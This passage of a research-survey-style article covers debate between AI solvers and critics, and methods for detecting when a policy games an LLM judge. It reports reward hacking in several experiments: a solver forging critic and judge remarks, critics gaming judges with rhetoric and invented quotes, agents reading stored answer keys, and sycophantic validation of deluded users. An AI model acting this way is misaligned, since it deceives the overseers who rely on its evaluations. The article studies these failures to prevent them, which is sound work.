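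This may not hold, because the opponent has to know which half is wrong, and a critic built from the same model as the policy may overlook the same errors, as both sides may have done with rings in KataGo's self-play. A dishonest player can also break an easy question into claims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even knowing that there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 billion parameters to play this version. The players settled into useless strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, though results from models that small are weak evidence about capable ones.

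### Google DeepMind's experiment

Most debate experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge reach better verdicts, without training the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train them, but still measured success by the judge's accuracy. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether debate stops a policy from gaming its judge during training.

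The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. The judge could solve about 67% of them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The same policy wrote a solution as the solver, then read it and wrote a short critique as the critic. It could reason privately in either role. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor and the critic received the rest, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. After training, developers would discard the critic and use only the solver's first answer.

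To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The MCC detects leniency better than accuracy does. For example, if 70 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 68 of them along with 24 of the 30 wrong ones, its accuracy is 74% but its MCC is only 0.29.

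| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

At peak performance, debate recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. That figure is rough because the result for true answers comes from one run. If that run had peaked one percentage point higher, the figure would have been 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate peaked higher than training with the judge alone, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

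The difference between the runs after the peak matters more than the two extra points. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's MCC fell, whereas with a critic, accuracy held and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop the judge-only run, so a method that is safe to run for too long is very useful.

Debate was slower to reach its peak. Only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, and Kenton and colleagues had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

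### What the solver and the critic learned

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. A solver trained with the judge alone assumed that letter 9 would always come next, and answered 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type it after some of the others, so the right answer is 704. The judge accepted the solution, which also contained made-up remarks from the critic and the judge, including one that the critic couldn't find any flaws.

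This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's checks became more superficial too, and its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Solvers trained with a critic didn't develop these habits, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often caught real mistakes. In one case, the solver's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root at the value the solver had chosen, and the judge ruled against the solver.

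Many critiques were much worse than this. The critic quibbled about the wording of problems, used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject the solution. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Later it rarely did, since it earned reward only when the judge voted against the solver. Kenton and colleagues accept a one-sided critic in principle. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt, and they care only whether the solver's answer is right. But they see the empty rhetoric as a sign that the critic was gaming the judge.

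Training also overrode the solver's instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told it to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, it gradually went back to solving the problems correctly and reached a similar peak accuracy. This happened with and without a critic. But a prompt is probably much easier to override than a motive acquired in training.

### Word limits and a weaker judge

Debate failed when critiques had no length limit. In early runs, the critic's messages grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues. If the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver can't learn from it.

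Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance between critic and solver, with similar results. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a judge that couldn't have found it. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, the critic will game the judge unless developers restrict the players.

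Developers could tell without an answer key that a critic was winning nearly every debate, but they would have a much harder time noticing that a word limit was suppressing useful criticism.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The policy gamed this judge faster, but adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy came close to what the normal judge achieved with a critic. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply, apparently because one critique was enough to keep it reliable.

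After the extra round, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had after a critique alone, but not because the players had become more honest. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with capitals and accusations. Kenton and colleagues don't have a detailed explanation of why debate works, so it is hard to predict when it will stop working.

### A critic that fooled the judge while accuracy rose

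Another research team got more mixed results from a similar experiment in 2026. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose in every set-up, and debate did better than the judge alone. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

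Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because the solver learns from differences in reward between its solutions. If the judge accepts 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it is wrong about most of the right answers, but they still earn eight times as much reward on average as the wrong ones.

A critic that games the judge may do less harm than a solver that does. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This holds only up to a point, since accuracy collapsed at Google DeepMind when the critic won almost every debate.

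Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the problems. The other team's policy could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why that team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own policy still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticizing. The length of the critiques may be a simpler explanation. The other team's critic could write several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues' critic also took over when it had no word limit. The judges also differed, although the other team saw the same behaviour develop more slowly with a stronger judge. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also had it in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. The other team showed results from only one random seed, so repeating their experiment with a 100-word limit on critiques would be a useful test.

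Critics can also learn to raise false alarms outside debate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When its reward depended on how concerning its findings looked, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by using models with no hidden bad behaviour for half of the training cases. This kept false alarms rare, but it worked because the researchers had planted the bad behaviour and knew which models had none. A debate about an unsolved problem has no such labels. Comparing answers in pairs doesn't always help either, since Kenton and colleagues found that it made their solver game the judge faster.

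### Does the critic need training?

Debate is supposed to keep working because the critic improves along with the policy. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this in preliminary runs, where frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found no need to train the critic. It used best-of-n selection as a lower-compute substitute for training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both solver and critic and a Qwen model as the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary prompted critic. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered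 it on formal proofs.

Both findings could be right. An ordinary critic may be good enough for the answers that best-of-n can reach, but a solver in a long training run can learn tactics, such as impersonating the judge, that a frozen critic hasn't learned to counter. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions, and the group says its method can't detect small benefits from a better critic.

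The judge matters at least as much as the critic. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training them. In three pairs, a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. So the capability gap that makes a critic useful to a judge may also make the judge easier to fool. But five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

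A capable critic may still fail to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to label solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, progress was slow. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. Such a judge could limit what debate can achieve, however strong the critic becomes.

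### What an answer key leaves untested

Debate is most useful for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research or long pieces of writing, but neither training experiment included such tasks. A criticism of a mathematical solution often points to a step that the judge can check. If the dispute is about whether an essay is insightful, the judge may have nothing to check, and the more persuasive player could win.

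Testing debate on mathematics may, in one respect, have understated how well it works. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A critic could find a real error in a solution whose answer was still correct, so the judge often had to work out the answer itself. The critic's job might be easier on tasks where a single flaw is enough to reject the work.

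The experiments also started with models that had no apparent tendency to deceive. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win, and Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. That risk seems greater when one model plays both roles.

For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and measuring the results with a more powerful judge that takes no part in training. This is risky, because the policies that learned to invent usage rules got top marks from a judge of this kind.

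## How to detect that a policy is gaming its evaluator

A rising reward can mean that a policy is getting better at its task or better at fooling its judge. Suppose the policy is right a share a of the time, and the judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. The judge then accepts this share of all answers:

a · t + (1 − a) · f

Suppose a policy answers correctly 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 56% of all answers. If the policy improves until it is correct 80% of the time, acceptance rises to 68%. But acceptance also rises to 68% if the policy is still correct only 60% of the time and has learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts half the time. The reward is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which policy is gaming the judge.

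Developers could tell whether a policy is gaming its evaluator by checking its answers against an answer key, but they mostly use judges on tasks where they don't have one, so they have to look for other signs.

### A small set of known answers

Developers can usually find some problems with known answers, even if most of their tasks lack them. They can exclude these problems from the reward and use them to track f, the judge's false-positive rate, during training.

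Zhou provides evidence that a judge's false-positive rate, f, rises when a policy learns to game the judge. After one round of training on a judge's verdicts, the original judge's f rose from 65% to 89% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter model, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy hardly changed.

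Accuracy alone gives a later warning. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before accuracy on the sampled training answers had peaked. Someone waiting for accuracy to fall would have let the policy practise on the judge's errors for longer. (Google DeepMind's debate experiment tracked a similar quantity, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.)

A small set of wrong answers can reveal only large changes in a judge's false-positive rate. With 100 wrong answers, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Some answers labeled wrong may also be correct. Wang checked 300 apparently wrong answers that judges had accepted, from runs in which the policy had changed its answer format. The program that extracted the final answers had misread 17 of them, so a few cases of apparent gaming were false alarms.

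The bigger problem is that the tasks with known answers may not be the ones where the policy games the judge. A judge could remain reliable on maths while the policy learns to invent usage rules when asked for an essay.

Adding impossible tasks to an evaluation can expose some gaming. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes automated systems that repeatedly rewrote prompts for work such as contract review, guided mostly by an LLM judge's scores. Some agents found stored answer keys and passed 100% of their tests, although their true capability was 68%. Wahi therefore planted *canary cases*, which no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The same idea could help test judges. If the task is to summarize a missing document, any summary is wrong, and nobody needs an answer key to know it. This would catch a policy that bluffs, but not one that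 makes subtle mistakes on tasks it can do.

### A second judge outside the training loop

Developers can also have a second judge score the policy's answers without using its scores as reward. If the first judge's scores keep rising and the second's don't, the policy is probably exploiting something peculiar to the first.

Liu and colleagues saw this signal work in one case and fail in another. When they used an ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters as the judge, its scores rose quickly while gpt-oss-120b's rose only a little, so comparing the two would have exposed the problem. But after they trained the same small model to imitate gpt-oss-120b, the policy fooled both, and its answers also fooled GPT-4.1.

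Wang took wrong answers that had fooled his Qwen judges and gave them to a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. At most 5% of the answers learned against the weakest Qwen judge fooled the Llama judge, compared with 7% to 36% of those learned against the two stronger Qwen judges. Some of these figures are too high because they include correct answers that were misread as wrong. A second judge would have caught many of these exploits, but it may catch fewer as the training judge improves. Zhou's results are less encouraging because the errors fooled judges from several model families.

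Disagreement between judges is a good reason to have a person read the answers. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the policy isn't gaming the judges, because they may all share the same error.

### Consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to look for mistakes without knowing any right answers. The method uses inputs whose true answers must be related in a known way. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can say which.

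Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. They also compared Leela's ratings before and after its own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after that move.

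Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with an algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions, they found up to nine times as many failures, so random checks can make an evaluator look safer than it is.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to one, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of 175 questions. Its forecasts for different wordings of the same question differed by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of 104 cases. In a test closer to grading, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. These models are old, and GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo, so current models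 probably do better.

A consistent evaluator can still be wrong. A judge that accepts invented usage rules however the policy words them will pass every rewording test. KataGo could give a ring of stones the same wrong evaluation in all eight rotations and reflections of the board.

Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations on such pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The increase may be noise, but there was no sign of a general improvement.

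Consistency checks are still worth running because they need no labels and work on the policy's current outputs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues) provides a collection of such tests for reward models, which rewrite inputs in ways that should not change the meaning or the ranking of answers.

### Attacking an evaluator before using it

The signals described so far help once training has begun. Before training the real policy, developers can also train a throwaway one against the evaluator, on problems with known answers, and count how many of its wrong answers the evaluator accepts. Tiwari and colleagues recommend this test.

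The attack has to resemble what the real policy might do. Wang cites AdvJudge-Zero, which finds short token strings that flip a judge's verdict, but this search would miss the fluent wrong solutions that fooled his own judges. A failed attack also proves little, as the cyclic attacker's late success against KataGo showed.

Training a policy against every candidate evaluator takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for benchmarks that predict the result. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to predict how good a language model will be after training.

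Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to predict overoptimization itself. They took 14 open reward models and used each to pick the best of up to 1,024 answers to 500 maths problems. As selection became stronger, they plotted the reward model's score and the true accuracy of the chosen answers, and defined the degree of overoptimization as

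γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve)

A γ of zero means that the reward model's score tracks the truth perfectly. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, so the paper tested 16 benchmark designs that need fewer calls to see which predicted it. The table shows what share of the variation in γ four of these designs explained, for answers from two policies.

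| Answers in the benchmark | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution, one wrong answer from an early version of GPT-4 | 3% | 1% |
| Three styles of a right answer and three of a wrong one, all from GPT-4o | 41% | 32% |
| One right answer rewritten by GPT-4o, one wrong answer from a random model | 82% | 60% |
| Three right and three wrong answers from random models | 94% | 84% |

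RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the first design for maths. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often pick the right answer by length alone. The last design gives credit only if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and varied answers leave fewer shortcuts of this kind.

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark solely because it predicts γ best. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in those results. Best-of-1,024 selection also moves a policy less than 6 nats from its starting point, and the benchmark answers come from ordinary models. These benchmarks can help developers choose between reward models, but they can't show that a reward model will remain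 reliable throughout a long training run.

A predictor that fits a handful of cases can fail on new ones. Wang looked for a better predictor by trying eight measures of a judge on eight policy-judge pairs. The best measure, which mostly reflects the scale of the judge's raw scores, had a correlation of 0.95 with how deeply policies fooled the judge, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang fixed this choice before testing it on three new judges, where its average error was 0.188, about twice the 0.095 for AUC. Three judges are too few to rank the two measures.

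### Putting the exploit into words

Reinforcement learning stores an exploit in billions of weights, where nobody can read it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) optimizes the model's instructions instead of its weights. It uses GEPA, an existing method that runs a model on a batch of tasks and shows the answers and rewards to a second, stronger model. The second model rewrites the instructions to increase the reward, and GEPA keeps the rewrites that succeed. An exploit that increases the reward therefore tends to end up in the instructions in plain English.

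A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did three tasks built with faulty rewards. The table shows the highest-scoring instructions for each task. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the hacking rate is the share of answers that used the exploit, out of those where it was possible.

| Task | What the faulty reward favours | Faulty reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint | Giving the hinted answer, which is wrong (hint in the question's metadata) | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
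| Replying to users with delusional ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Linking two words through common phrases, then criticizing the result | Leaving out the criticism | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The winning instructions for the word task told the model to state "Valid." confidently for each link and never express doubt. The winning instructions for the second task told it to work out from a user's history whether to be "The Validator" or "The Grounding Guide".

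Biddulph and Carroll then measured how often a monitoring model could find the exploit in these instructions and in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. For runs that hacked often on the word task, it found the exploit 93% of the time in the instructions and 1% of the time in the reasoning. The 93% comes from runs where they asked the second model to look for exploits. Without that request, only one run learned to hack often, and the monitor found the exploit 32% of the time. The instructions' advantage on the delusion task is also less certain, because a different monitor found the exploit in the reasoning much more often.

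Once the exploit is written out in words, someone can delete it. When another model was given a description of the exploit and removed the offending lines from the word task's instructions, the average hacking rate fell from 47% to 25% and the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49. With only a general request to remove exploits, the hacking rate fell only to 43%. On the other two tasks, the general request worked about as well as the specific one.

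This makes prompt optimization a promising way to test a reward before training. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls. But in two of the three tasks, no instructions fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, so reinforcement learning can find strategies that prompt optimization misses. All three exploits could also be described in a sentence or two, which may not be true of the ordinary mistakes that fooled Wang's judges. Instructions can also encourage an exploit indirectly. One set of instructions told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support delusions with pseudoscience.

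Other researchers examine the policy's internal activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that these differ clearly between eight overoptimized answers and eight normal ones. The sample is very small, and the comparison requires already knowing which answers are overoptimized.

### Which signals to combine

The evidence favours using prompt optimization and a short attack before training, then tracking the judge's false-positive rate throughout training on answers whose correctness is known. Prompt optimization finds exploits that people can describe, and the attack can find ones they can't. The false-positive rate deserves the most weight during training because it directly measures how often the judge accepts wrong answers, while the reward also rises when the policy gives more right answers. A second judge and consistency checks are best for choosing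 which answers people should read, especially on tasks without an answer key. Nobody has tested this combination in one training run.

Developers also need to decide which signals override others. In Wahi's system, an LLM's approval can never override a failed mechanical check. By the same logic, if the false-positive rate on known answers rises along with the reward, developers should stop training even if every judge approves of the new answers.
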